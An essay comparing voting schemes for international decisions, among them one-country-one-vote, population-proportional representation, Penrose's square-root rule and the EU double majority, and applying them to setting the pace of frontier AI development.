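Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with nearly 1.5 billion, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. The 97 smallest members have only about 4% of the world's people but could outvote the other 96. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that everyone affected should have a say on equal terms.

But the rule protects small countries. If everyone on earth had one vote, India and China would together have about 35% of the votes. An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans, and most likely nobody from Tuvalu or Denmark. A worldwide vote would also depend on governments that don't hold free elections to run this one fairly.

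In 1946 the mathematician Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise, in which a country's votes would be proportional to the square root of its population. If each of a country's N voters is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the chance that one person's vote decides the country's position is roughly proportional to 1/√N. Giving the country √N votes makes up for this, so citizens of large and small countries have about the same influence. India has almost 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but would have only about 380 times as many votes. Real voters don't fit the assumption of independent, evenly split votes, least of all where one party controls the news.

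Most European Union laws need the support of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under a similar rule for the pace of frontier AI, neither a group of tiny states nor a few giant ones could decide alone.

Any of these rules would greatly reduce American influence over frontier AI. The United States would have one vote in 193, four seats in 100, or, under Penrose's rule, about half as many votes as India. The American government therefore has little reason to accept any of them while most of the leading companies are in the United States, unless it comes to fear other countries' AI, or its own, more than being outvoted.
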